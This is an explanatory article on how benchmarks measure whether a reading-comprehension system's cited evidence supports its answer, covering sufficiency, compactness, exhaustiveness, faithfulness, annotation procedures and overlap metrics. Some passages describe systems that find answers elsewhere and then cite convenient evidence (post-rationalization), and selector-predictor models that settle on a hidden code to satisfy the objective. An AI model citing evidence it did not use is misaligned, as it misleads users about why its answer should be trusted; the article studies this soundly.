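# Measuring whether the evidence a reading-comprehension system cites supports its answer

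## What does it mean for cited evidence to support an answer?

Machine reading comprehension is the task of getting a computer to answer questions about a text. Researchers long graded such systems on the answer alone. But Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020) point out in *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* that a model can reach high accuracy by exploiting biases in a dataset, without the reading skills that the accuracy is meant to show.

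One remedy is to require the system to point to the part of the text that justifies its answer. That part is the evidence, though some papers call it a rationale, supporting facts or an explanation. *ExpMRC* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of this kind in English and Chinese. The system receives a passage and a question, and returns an answer and a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of the passage. Human annotators chose spans for the same questions as the gold evidence, and the system scores well if its span agrees with theirs.

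A short invented text shows most of what can go right and wrong. Its first paragraph reads:

> The bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of work. It closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened two years later. A toll was charged until 1988.

The question is "In what year did the bridge reopen?" and the answer is 1976. The annotators marked "closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened two years later" as the gold evidence, which is 10 tokens long (a token is the unit for counting text, usually a word, or a character in Chinese). "1976" does not occur in the gold evidence, so the reader has to add two to 1974. The sentence "It reopened in 1976." in a later paragraph gives the year directly, but the annotators did not mark it.

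### Why a right answer needs the right passage

Suppose a system answers 1976 and cites "A toll was charged until 1988." The answer is correct, but the cited sentence gives a reader no reason to believe it.

When the cited evidence doesn't support a correct answer, the main problem is that the reader cannot tell the answer is correct. Cui and colleagues write that an answer on its own "could not convince the users", and the sentence about the toll does not help. A reader who checks that sentence must either reject a correct answer or read the whole text, which is the work a citation should save.

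*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much work that is. In the study, 162 people judged AI-generated answers about three science news articles, and about 30% of the answers were deliberately made wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. People with the three paragraphs took 33.0 seconds per answer, against 45.8 seconds for those with the full article, and their accuracy was similar (83.1% and 85.7%). People with the explanation were fastest, at 25.4 seconds, but they accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right.

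The group with the paragraphs leaned slightly the other way and accepted 64.7%. Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to settle it. If so, that is the toll case: a reader discards a good answer for want of a good passage. (A search algorithm chose these paragraphs after the fact, so the experiment measures the value of having a relevant passage to hand, and not how well any system cites.)

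Many readers never check citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Participants inspected a citation on only 9.77% of the answers that had one. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random links from other people's questions, though they trusted answers with random links less than those with valid ones. In a study with only 12 students, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports hover and click rates below 25% on all nine chat systems tested.

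*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which, by contrast, 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim. The students in the chat study were also told to judge accuracy, so the task alone probably does not explain the gap. One difference is that Warren's participants could reveal the passage itself with a click, whereas a chatbot usually links to a whole web page.

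Wrong evidence does not harm a reader who never checks it, as long as the answer is right. The harm comes on a later question where the answer is wrong, because this reader cannot tell a wrong answer with a citation from a right one.

It is not rare for a system to give the right answer with the wrong evidence. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) includes an error analysis on questions about books, in which 14.2% of a model's predictions had the right answer and the wrong evidence. Typically the model had relied on knowledge from its training or on the wrong passage. Only 33.0% of the predictions had the right answer, so more than four in ten of the right answers came with wrong evidence.

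Stronger models also sometimes cite the wrong evidence for correct answers. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested systems on long PDF documents, using gold evidence from an automated pipeline instead of human annotators. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 on answers but 59.0 when the cited region also had to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.1 and 76.0. Ma, Li and colleagues are concerned about law, finance and medicine, where professionals have to trace each conclusion to its source.

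### Four things that "support" can mean

The toll sentence clearly does not support the answer. It is harder to say what would, because people use "support" for at least four different properties, and evidence can have some of them without the others, even in a text as short as the one about the bridge.

Evidence is sufficient if a reader can derive the answer from it without the rest of the text. The natural test is to show a reader only the question and the evidence. Cui and colleagues had their annotators confirm that they could pick out the correct answer this way, and Ma and colleagues give the same task to a language model. The gold evidence for the bridge passes this test because a reader can add two years to 1974 to get 1976.

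It passes only with the reader's help, though. The words "closed for repairs in 1974" do not name what closed, and the reader assumes it was the bridge because the question is about the bridge. That assumption would be risky if the text also described a ferry. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) studies passages that models extracted from human rights cases. Its annotators had to decide whether they could be confident of a violation "based on the rationales alone", but the instructions let them look in the surrounding text for an unstated subject or consult a definition given elsewhere. This seems sensible, because otherwise a lot of good evidence would fail just for using a pronoun.

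Evidence can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. If the question is what year something reopened, "closed for repairs in 1974" and "reopened two years later" are both relevant, but the reader needs both to work out that the answer is 1976. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) takes this distinction from the law of evidence, where relevance is a property of a single exhibit and sufficiency is a property of the whole record.

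A passage can contain the words of an answer without supporting it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a system that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. The document contains the word "Berlin" but has no information about capitals.

Sufficiency alone is too easy to achieve, because a system could cite the entire text every time. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) makes this point and also requires the evidence to be compact, meaning that it contains few words in few separate pieces. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) define compactness more strictly in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, where every token must be necessary, so that removing any one would change the answer or make it hard to reach.

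The two definitions disagree about the bridge. "Closed in 1974 and reopened two years later" is enough to give 1976, so "for repairs" fails the strict test. But a span has to be unbroken, and cutting those two words would split it. Even "closed" may be unnecessary, since "1974 and reopened two years later" would probably be enough for a reader willing to guess what happened in 1974. In practice, a couple of spare words don't slow a reader down, but checking an answer against a cited chapter takes nearly as long as checking it with no citation.

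Evidence is exhaustive if it includes every passage in the text that supports the answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call such evidence "comprehensive" in *ERASER*, a benchmark that collects several datasets with human-marked evidence. They observe that evidence can be sufficient without being comprehensive. In the bridge example, the gold evidence is sufficient but not exhaustive because it leaves out "It reopened in 1976." That sentence is a copy, meaning a passage outside the gold evidence that establishes the same fact by itself. Copies are common in long documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that they affect roughly one in five to one in three questions in the two collections it audited.

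When more than one passage gives the answer, evidence cannot be both exhaustive and strictly compact. If a system cites both passages about the reopening, readers can still get the answer from one after any token is removed from the other, so no individual token is necessary. The choice between the two properties depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking the year needs one good passage, while a lawyer looking for every clause that extends a deadline needs all of them and would not mind some repetition.

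A second reason to care about what the evidence leaves out arises when the "reader" is a machine. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* studies pairs of models in which one selects words from a text and the other predicts a label from only those words. The two models can settle on a code in which the selector picks the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other, whatever those words are. The predictor then gets every label right from a single word. The selection is formally sufficient and compact, but it doesn't explain why the text has that label.

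The fix was to require that the words left out not be enough to predict the label. Shen and colleagues avoid the trick more simply, by defining sufficiency in terms of what a person could work out.

The last property is faithfulness, which means that the model used the cited evidence to reach its answer. A system could instead get 1976 from the later paragraph or from its training, and only then look for something to cite and choose the gold evidence. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The output would be identical to that of a system that read the first paragraph and did the arithmetic, so distinguishing the two requires experiments on the model.

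How much faithfulness matters again depends on the reader. For someone who only wants to know when the bridge reopened, the passage proves the year, however the system arrived at it. Faithfulness matters much more to someone deciding whether to rely on the system for many other questions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a textual explanation does not necessarily show the model's inner mechanism.

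Systems also fail in the opposite way, by citing a passage they used that does not state the answer. Wallat and colleagues would not call that citation faithful, because their definition also requires the passage to support the statement. Here it is more helpful to treat use and support separately, because a passage can have either without the other.

The terms used in this literature can be misleading. In *MiniVer-V* (2026), a benchmark for verifying short videos, a verdict counts as "faithful" if the evidence the model selected shares at least one item with the set that human annotators marked. This measures agreement with the annotators, and a model could score high while ignoring the evidence it cited. *ProvenAI* (2026) distinguishes more carefully by separately measuring whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a source changes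 the answer or the citations.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most benchmarks test none of the four properties directly. They compare the cited evidence with the gold evidence and count what the two have in common. Let C be the set of units that the system cites and G the set of units in the gold evidence, where a unit may be a token, a sentence or a paragraph. Write |C| for the number of units in C, and C ∩ G for the units that are in both. Then:

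precision = |C ∩ G| / |C|

recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the cited evidence that the annotators marked. Recall is the share of the annotators' evidence that the system cited. Evidence F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and by convention it is zero when there is no overlap. It equals 2 × |C ∩ G| / (|C| + |G|), where C is the set of evidence the system cited and G is the set the annotators marked.

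People combine precision and recall using their harmonic mean, F1, because it stays close to the lower of the two. A system that cites the whole of a long text has perfect recall and almost no precision, so its F1 is close to zero, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

Units can match without being identical. *ProvenAI* counts a cited document as correct if its title shares enough words with the title of an expected one. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a language model decides whether the retrieved passages cover the key content of each piece of gold evidence. With such loose matching, one cited passage may cover two gold ones, so precision and recall can have different numerators. The shorter form of F1 then no longer applies, but the harmonic mean still does. Spans that overlap only partly need further rules.

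The formulas only loosely measure the four properties. Superfluous text lowers precision, but so does a copy that lies outside G, even though it is good evidence. Recall measures exhaustiveness only if the annotators marked everything that supports the answer. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge this, so they collected exhaustive evidence for part of their test data. The formulas do not measure faithfulness at all, because neither C nor G depends on how the model reached its answer.

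Comparing a system's evidence with the annotators' measures sufficiency only indirectly. A system that cites all of a sufficient passage chosen by the annotators has cited sufficient evidence, but if their passage is insufficient, the system can match it perfectly and still leave the reader unable to derive the answer.

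## How do annotators mark the evidence?

The gold evidence, G, depends on the annotators' instructions. Four datasets published between 2018 and 2021 used quite different instructions, which would produce four different versions of G for the text about the bridge.

### Four procedures and one bridge

The annotators of ExpMRC worked on questions that already had answers. Cui and colleagues first had them skip questions about the whole passage, such as what its best title would be, because the evidence might be very long. The annotators also skipped questions that need outside knowledge, because no span of the passage could justify the answer, and questions whose evidence would merely repeat the question with the answer filled in.

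For each remaining question, annotators read the question and the correct answer, then copied out the smallest span that supports the answer, even if it was not a complete sentence. They could not see each other's spans. Each question received two to four references, where a reference is one annotator's version of the gold evidence. Every span was checked before the test for sufficiency.

Two of these instructions conflict in the bridge example. The smallest span that supports 1976 is "reopened in 1976", in the later paragraph, but that span just repeats the question with the answer filled in, which is a reason to skip the question. Cui and colleagues also encouraged annotators to choose evidence that takes some reasoning. An annotator who follows that advice marks "closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened two years later", the 10 tokens used as the gold evidence so far.

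Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HOTPOTQA*, a dataset of 112,779 questions meant to require more than one passage. They showed a crowd worker two paragraphs from Wikipedia, usually the openings of two articles, one of which links to the other. The worker wrote a question that needs both paragraphs, gave the answer, and picked the sentences that determine it. Software had already split the text into sentences, so the worker could only pick whole ones.

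In the published example, the question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun, and the gold evidence is five of the eight sentences. Three would probably be enough: one about Andrew Wood's death days before the release, one identifying him as the lead singer of an earlier band, and one naming that band. The other two introduce Mother Love Bone and its frontman, which makes the reasoning easier to follow. A system that cited only the first three would have a recall of 3/5 and an F1 of 0.75.

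The bridge question needs only one paragraph. Yang and colleagues didn't want such questions, but they judged about 6% of a sample of 100 to be of this kind. The gold evidence for the bridge question depends on which paragraph the question writer was looking at. A worker who wrote it from the first paragraph would mark the sentence about the repairs, and perhaps also the sentence before it, which names the bridge, while a worker who had the later paragraph on screen would mark "It reopened in 1976."

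In *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) present QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. One group of people wrote the questions, and another answered them and marked the evidence. The question writers saw only a paper's title and abstract, so they did not know the answer or whether the paper contained one.

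Other people then read the full paper and decided whether it answered the question. If it did, they selected the smallest set of paragraphs, tables and figures that contained the answer, and wrote a short answer of their own. They had to prefer text unless only a table or figure contained the information. When several paragraphs could serve as evidence, they had to prefer those that answered the question adequately and, among those, the ones that came earlier in the paper.

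In the bridge example, such a reader would mark the whole first paragraph because it comes first and answers the question. The gold evidence would then include the irrelevant sentence about the toll and leave out the paragraph that states the year directly.

DeYoung and colleagues mostly reused existing annotations for ERASER. In three of its seven datasets, the original annotators had marked enough evidence to support the answer, but not necessarily all of it. One of these datasets has yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, another covers the results of clinical trials, and the third covers whether a film review is positive. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to go through some of those documents again and mark all the supporting evidence. In the bridge example, the new annotators would mark both the sentence about the repairs and "It reopened in 1976."

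Suppose a system cites the sentence "It closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened two years later." Its evidence F1 would depend on whose instructions the annotators had followed:

| Instructions | Gold evidence for the bridge | Unit | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | "closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened two years later" | token | 0.95 |
| Yang and colleagues | the first two sentences | sentence | 0.67 |
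| Dasigi and colleagues | the whole first paragraph | paragraph | 1.00 |
| DeYoung and colleagues, exhaustive | the sentence about the repairs and "It reopened in 1976." | token | 0.85 |

The citation is equally useful to a reader in all four rows. (The second row assumes that the worker also marked the sentence that names the bridge. Without it, the score would be 1.00. In the third row, the system can only cite the paragraph that contains its sentence.)

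### The size of the unit

When annotators mark evidence in small units, a system loses points for differing by a few words at the edge of a span, where the annotator's choice was often arbitrary. Large units let a system get full marks without showing the reader where to look.

In 2021, Cui and colleagues measured the first effect by scoring the sentence that contained the annotated evidence as if a system had cited it. This sentence scored between 85.2 and 91.6 on the four parts of ExpMRC, which is roughly the best a system restricted to single sentences could do. Human annotators' spans, scored against each other, did better by 0.5 points on the English Wikipedia questions and by 9.4 points on the Chinese ones. A system could therefore find the right sentence every time and still score clearly below a person, either because the sentence contains extra words or because the evidence continues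 into the next sentence.

*LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark about scientific papers, shows the second effect. It stores the text of each piece of evidence, but its public scorer checks only the page when the evidence is a span of text, an equation or a citation. A system that names the right page therefore gets full credit, even though the reader must still search that page for the evidence.

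One compromise is to let software define the units in advance. For their benchmark on PDF documents, Ma and colleagues used a program that divides each page into elements such as text blocks, tables and images, and the gold evidence consists of whole elements. They wanted to avoid the inconsistency of hand-drawn boxes. In one earlier dataset, the overlap between two people's boxes was only half of the total area the boxes covered. Fixed elements remove disputes about edges, but a long text block may still contain a lot of text irrelevant to the answer.

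No fixed unit of evidence is likely to suit every question. In *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), annotators could highlight whatever spans of a research paper best served a search query. For one query about parsing algorithms, they highlighted a single 92-character sentence in a 4,700-character passage, but 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in another. A benchmark scored by passage would treat both passages as the same amount of evidence.

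### One span or several

ExpMRC allows only one unbroken span per reference. Cui and colleagues chose this because a model then only has to predict a start and an end, which makes the task much easier. If the useful words are not adjacent, the annotator may include the words between them, as long as these extra words are no more than 30% of the length of the useful ones.

The bridge evidence may need this allowance. If "for repairs" is unnecessary, the useful part is "closed in 1974 and reopened two years later". That part has 8 tokens, and the 2 tokens of filler equal 25% of its length.

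The limit rules out other questions entirely. Answering "How many years after the bridge opened did the toll end?" requires the first and third sentences. A single span covering both would have to include the whole sentence about the repairs, which would put it far over the 30% limit. An annotator following HotpotQA's rules would mark the two sentences separately.

Cui and colleagues report that one span was enough in over 90% of cases, but their passages are short, with average lengths between about 150 and 470 tokens. In QASPER, which uses entire research papers, 55.5% of the answerable questions with purely textual evidence needed more than one paragraph. A benchmark with single spans therefore mostly tests questions whose evidence is in one place, and does little to measure whether a system can gather evidence from several. When a single span has to include filler between the useful words,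 the filler becomes part of the gold evidence, and a system that cites only the useful words loses recall.

### Minimal or exhaustive

ERASER's annotations give a rough idea of how much a minimal annotation leaves out. In the validation data on clinical trials, the original annotators marked about 1.3 passages per question, covering 1.38% of the article, while the exhaustive annotators marked about five, covering 4.47%. In the film reviews, the marked share rose from 7.45% to 19.10%, partly because the exhaustive annotators marked longer spans (12.8 tokens on average, against 6.6). These differences are large, but the comparison is not exact because the exhaustive figures come from smaller samples of documents.

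A system's score depends on whether annotators mark minimal or exhaustive evidence. For example, an article might contain five equally good passages, each of which is sufficient evidence. A minimal annotator marks one of them, and an exhaustive annotator marks all five. A system that cites one of the five at random has a one in five chance of an F1 of 1 against the minimal annotation, and otherwise gets 0. Against the exhaustive annotation, its precision is always 1, its recall is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. A system that cites all five gets an F1 of 0.33 against the minimal annotation and 1 against the exhaustive one.

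Precision against exhaustive gold evidence comes closest to measuring what a reader who needs one good passage wants to know, which neither F1 measures. It measures how much of the cited text is good evidence and does not penalise the system for stopping at one passage.

Exhaustively marking the evidence in a whole training set would be very expensive. DeYoung and colleagues hired medical professionals to mark clinical trials this way, which took an average of 31 minutes and cost an average of $13 per article. Crowd workers unexpectedly took 21 minutes per Wikipedia article, so their $1.50 fee came to little more than $4 an hour. Film reviews took only five minutes each.

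Newer benchmarks on long documents still mostly mark minimal evidence. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which has 2,250 questions about collections of PDF files, asked annotators for the minimal set of pages required to answer. For *DocScope* (2026), human reviewers checked whether the gold evidence was complete, but they counted a page as missing only if it was indispensable. If a page could support the answer but the existing evidence was already sufficient, they classed it as duplicate evidence. This is a reasonable test of whether the gold evidence is sufficient, but a system that cites the duplicate page can still be penalized.

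### What the annotators know

ExpMRC's annotators saw the correct answer before they looked for evidence, because the answers already existed and an annotator who got one wrong would have had to look it up anyway to find the right evidence. Seeing the answer first ensures that all references are evidence for the same answer. It also makes the annotators' task easier than the system's, so Cui and colleagues treat the human scores as a rough ceiling.

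QASPER's annotators had to find the answer and the evidence together, as a system does, and some got the answer wrong. Dasigi and colleagues checked 100 questions that several people had answered and judged 75.8% of the answers correct. An annotator who gave a wrong answer presumably marked evidence for it, so a system that cites the right paragraph may not match that reference. Having several references reduces this problem, because the scorer uses whichever one best matches the system's output, and at least one answer was correct for 98% of these questions.

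For some answers, annotators have no text to mark as evidence. If a question asks whether the researchers did something, the answer can be "no" because the paper never mentions it. About 3% of QASPER's answerable questions are like this.

Question writers who can see the passage can easily borrow its wording, and a system can then find the evidence by matching words. QASPER's question writers saw only the title and abstract, so they could not borrow wording from the rest of the paper. Cui and colleagues tried to filter out the easy cases afterwards by skipping evidence that repeats the question, but this only partly worked. In the two parts of ExpMRC that come from school exams, matching words still found the evidence for about six in ten questions. Part of a high evidence score on such questions may therefore reflect shared wording rather than an understanding of what supports the answer.

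*SciEGQA* (2025) reversed the usual order by having annotators draw boxes around regions of scientific papers before anyone wrote a question. Each region had to be complete and minimal, and every question had to be answerable entirely from the regions chosen for it. This leaves much less room for disagreement about which evidence is right, but the questions have to fit the regions, and the method omits some information that spans several pages.

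### Crowd workers and experts

Annotators need expertise most when a layperson cannot tell which passages support the answer. Recski and colleagues, who are researchers in natural language processing, did the highlighting themselves, but they concede that only a specialist in parsing could reliably judge some of the passages on that subject. They generated 906 queries but annotated passages for only the first 20, which produced 100 passages with 78 gold spans in total. They did not measure how well the annotators agreed. In a set this small, a handful of debatable highlights can visibly change a system's score.

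Yang and colleagues relied on crowd workers to collect HotpotQA's more than 100,000 questions, and paid bonuses to those who produced the most examples or worked the fastest. Cui and colleagues hired graduate students in English or Chinese at about $0.50 per span, and locked the system after 300 annotations a day to keep tired annotators from working carelessly. Dasigi and colleagues paid their readers by the hour, about $25 on average, to put quality before quantity, and required them to pass an exam first.

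None of these projects tested how pay affects the evidence annotators mark. But an annotator who earns more by working faster has a reason to stop at the first passage that is enough to support the answer. If annotators do stop there, the gold evidence would more often leave out passages that repeat the same information, and systems that cite those passages would lose points.

### Evidence marked by models

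Ma and colleagues called manual annotation "prohibitively expensive" and had models produce the gold evidence for all 1,897 of their questions. A model first searched the parsed documents and collected related elements into a package. A model then wrote a question and answer from the package, so the evidence again came before the question.

The first of two subsequent checks tested whether the evidence was sufficient, using a model as the reader. This test was more lenient than the one in ExpMRC because the model also received screenshots of the full pages and an outline of how the evidence leads to the answer. Evidence that was too short could therefore pass if the missing piece was elsewhere on the same page.

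In the second check, Ma and colleagues masked one element at a time and asked a model to answer again. They labelled an element crucial if the model failed without it, and measured a system's recall against these crucial elements. The average package had 2.6 elements, of which about 1.6 were crucial.

This neatly automates the strict form of compactness, but it has the same problem with copies. If the package for the bridge held both passages about the reopening, neither would count as crucial. Ma and colleagues discard questions with no crucial element, so they would drop the bridge question from the benchmark, even though it has more support than most. They also had human experts evaluate the data.

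*Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) compared evidence sentences chosen by two 2024 models with those chosen by human experts. The models tended to choose fewer sentences, often just one. Gemma2-27B had a precision of 86.4 and a recall of 78.3, so it mostly chose good sentences but missed some that the experts considered necessary. If gold evidence marked by a model has this bias, a system that cites everything a reader needs will lose precision. Newer models may well do better.

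The ambiguity remains when several models mark the evidence. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a dataset on exaggerated claims in research papers, had several models select supporting sentences by number, which avoids the risk of misquoting the text. The models typically agreed on the core evidence but differed in how much context they included and which of several valid passages they chose. Human annotators face the same two choices with the bridge.

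Checks on model-written evidence vary widely. Liu and colleagues describe automated checks that each piece of evidence is attached to the paper it is supposed to come from. These catch some invented sources, but a passage can be in the right paper and still not support the answer.

*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) is a worse case. In this benchmark, systems explain why pairs of biomedical claims seem to contradict each other. The model that marked the evidence copied spans from the claims instead of finding support in the abstracts. A system can therefore score well by copying part of its input, and simple word-matching methods scored highest. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the task measures substring retrieval, but a reader who saw only the scores would not know this.

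Human checks of model-proposed evidence can be strict. For *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which works with whole documents instead of spans, OpenAI's o3 model proposed the evidence for 1,005 questions. Human annotators checked whether the documents justified every clue in the question and were enough to answer all of it. If not, they searched the web for at least 20 minutes for better evidence before giving up. The check left 830 questions and removed about one in six, mostly because neither the model nor the annotators had found sufficient evidence.

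## How is the overlap between cited and annotated evidence computed?

After annotators mark the gold evidence, a program compares it with the evidence the system cited. Benchmarks use several formulas for this comparison, and the same citation can succeed under one and fail under another.

Two citations from the bridge text show the differences. Its first paragraph has 27 tokens, and the gold evidence ("closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened two years later") is tokens 12 to 21. Suppose one system cites the whole second sentence, tokens 11 to 21, which adds only the word "It", and another cites "reopened two years later", tokens 18 to 21. A reader can work out 1976 from the whole sentence but not from the four-word citation, which leaves out 1974.

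### Exact match

The simplest measure gives credit only if the cited evidence C and the gold evidence G are identical:

exact match = 1 if C = G, and 0 otherwise

Under exact match, both bridge citations score 0, and the whole sentence fails only because of the word "It". For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues thought exact match was probably too strict, because an extra token ruins the match "but not usually the meaning". Cui and colleagues left exact match out of ExpMRC because the evidence there is long, averaging between 23 and 52 tokens, and a machine will rarely get both ends right.

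Exact match makes more sense when the units are whole sentences, because a system can't get their boundaries wrong, but it is still demanding. Yang and colleagues report both exact match and F1 for HotpotQA. Their 2018 baseline picked exactly the right sentences for about 22% of the questions but had an evidence F1 of about 67 out of 100, so it evidently often found some of the right sentences while missing others or adding wrong ones.

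### F1 over sentences, paragraphs or tokens

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, gives partial credit when the cited evidence only partly matches the annotated evidence. HotpotQA applies it to sets of sentences, and Dasigi and colleagues apply it to sets of paragraphs, figures and tables in QASPER. Comparing sets works well for QASPER because it can include figures, which may have no words to compare.

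ExpMRC computes F1 over the tokens in the cited and annotated evidence. Cui and colleagues argue that evidence is meant to give enough information to support the answer, so a citation that differs slightly from the annotators' should still get most of the credit. They compute this score whether or not the system's answer is right.

The whole second sentence shares 10 tokens with the gold evidence. Its precision is 10/11, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.95. "Reopened two years later" shares 4 tokens, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.57.

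The 0.57 gives partial credit for citing four tenths of the words, but a reader can't partly work out the year from them. If overlap were measured in whole sentences, both systems would have to cite the second sentence and would get the same score.

### Intersection over union

ERASER also uses intersection over union (IoU), which computer vision researchers use to compare two boxes drawn around an object. For two spans of text, it is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that either covers:

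IoU = |C ∩ G| / |C ∪ G|

The whole second sentence has an IoU of 10/11, or 0.91, and "reopened two years later" has an IoU of 4/10, or 0.4. For a single pair of spans, token F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank citations in the same order. An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

The difference comes from what DeYoung and colleagues do next. They count a cited span as a match if its IoU with any gold span is above 0.5, and then calculate F1 over spans instead of tokens:

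precision = matches / number of cited spans

recall = matches / number of gold spans

For example, if annotators marked three spans in a film review and a system cites four, two of which match annotated spans, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.67 and its IoU F1 is 0.57.

In the bridge example there is one gold span and one cited span, so the IoU F1 can only be 0 or 1. Citing the whole sentence scores 1. Citing "Reopened two years later" scores 0, although it received partial credit under token F1. The documentation of the software haspi, *External benchmarks*, describes the same simplification for a dataset of social media posts. Each post has one piece of gold evidence, so IoU F1 is the share of posts with an IoU above 0.5.

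A single word can decide whether a span matches. The span "and reopened two years later" has an IoU of exactly 0.5 and misses, while "1974 and reopened two years later" has an IoU of 0.6 and matches. Here the extra word, "1974", is the one the reader needs. But "closed for repairs in 1974 and" also matches with an IoU of 0.6, even though it omits the reopening.

A citation can also fail to match because it is too long. The first two sentences together are 21 tokens long and include all 10 tokens of the gold evidence, so their IoU is 10/21, or 0.48. A reader would probably prefer this citation to the gold evidence because it names the bridge.

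Requiring an IoU above 0.5 ensures that each span matches at most one other, as long as the cited spans don't overlap each other and neither do the gold spans. Two spans with an IoU above 0.5 share more than half of each span's tokens, so two spans that don't overlap can't both match the same span. The number of cited spans that match therefore equals the number of gold spans that match, and a program can count either.

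With a lower threshold, a ten-token citation could match two neighbouring gold spans of five tokens each. Some programs use one anyway, such as saliency-based-citation's citation-scoring script, *run_eval_iou.py*, which defaults to 0.4. "Reopened two years later" scores exactly 0.4, so its result would depend on whether the program requires "at least" or "more than" 0.4. No threshold of this kind measures whether the reader has enough text to derive the answer.

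The IoU rule is better than token F1 at separating connected passages from scattered words. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) compared methods for finding the words behind a model's classification of a film review. Their own method had a token F1 of 0.473 and an IoU F1 of 0.163. The nine existing methods were almost tied on token F1, between 0.425 and 0.436, but their IoU F1 ranged from 0.036 to 0.125. Many such methods highlight individual words, and one correct word inside a ten-word gold span raises token F1 a little but has an IoU of only 0.1 with the span.

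These token F1 scores are also less impressive than they look, because a system that cited every word of every review would score slightly higher than the best method in the comparison. The annotators marked 31.4% of the words on average, so that system would have a precision of about 0.31, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of nearly 0.48. Its IoU F1 would be close to zero, because a span covering the whole review will rarely match any gold span.

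Token F1 and IoU F1 can rank two systems in opposite orders. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of a model on film reviews. The version trained without human-marked evidence had the higher token F1 (0.322 against 0.285), but its IoU F1 was only 0.012, against 0.124 for the version trained with that evidence.

### Shared words or shared positions

The formulas don't specify when C and G share a token. A program can compare positions, so that token 15 of the text matches only itself, or it can compare words, so that any "in" matches any other "in".

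ferret, a software library with scoring code based on ERASER's, compares positions. It represents evidence as a list with one entry for each word of the text, which is true if the word belongs to the evidence. Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* compares words. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the script scores answers, but the same calculation works for evidence. It counts repeated words as often as they occur in both texts and ignores their order. Cui and colleagues ask systems for the evidence as text, which suits a comparison of words.

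Suppose a system cites "The bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of work." This sentence is useless for this question. It shares no positions with the gold evidence, so its F1 by position is 0, but it shares the words "in" and "years", so its F1 by words is 0.2. The sentence "It reopened in 1976." states the answer. Its F1 by position is also 0, and its F1 by words is only slightly higher, at 0.29, because it shares "reopened" and "in".

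Comparing words has an advantage over comparing positions when a text repeats a sentence exactly. If the sentence about the repairs also appeared in a summary at the end, a system that cited it there would get the same word-based F1 as for citing the original, but a position-based F1 of 0.

The disadvantage of F1 by words is that it ignores word order. "Reopened in 1974 and closed for repairs two years later" contains the same ten words as the gold evidence, so its F1 is 1, although it gives the wrong year for the reopening. A model that writes out its evidence could produce this wording even if it isn't in the text, whereas a system that can only copy unbroken spans could not.

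A measure's name does not always show whether it compares words or positions. In *ClaimDiff*, Ko, Seong and colleagues (2022) had models explain how one news claim strengthens or weakens another. Some models pointed to a span in the claim, and others wrote a list of phrases. Ko and colleagues scored both kinds of output with token F1 and IoU F1. Written phrases have no positions, so a program must either compare their words or first find the phrases in the claim.

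### Cleaning the text before counting words

Before checking which words match, the Hugging Face script converts the text to lowercase, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and then splits the text at the spaces.

Deleting punctuation matters even when the citation is the whole second sentence of the bridge text. If the program only split that sentence at the spaces, the last token would be "later." with a full stop, which does not match "later" in the gold evidence. The citation would share 9 tokens with the gold evidence instead of 10, and its F1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.86.

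Deleting punctuation also causes errors. "3.5" becomes "35", so the script treats tolls of 3.5 dollars and 35 dollars as the same. The method in VisualQA's *Results Format Overview*, which scores answers to questions about images, keeps decimal points. It also turns number words into digits, so "2 years later" fully matches "two years later", whereas in the SQuAD script "2" and "two" are different tokens.

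These rules are designed for English. In the Chinese parts of ExpMRC, each character is a token, so two different words that share a character get some credit. Token F1 scores in the two languages are therefore not quite comparable, even with the same formula.

Comparing positions doesn't require this cleaning, as long as the system and the annotators split the text into the same tokens.

### Systems that give every token a weight

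Some systems give every token in the text a weight for how much it mattered, instead of selecting a passage. To calculate F1 or IoU for such a system, someone has to decide how many tokens count as cited.

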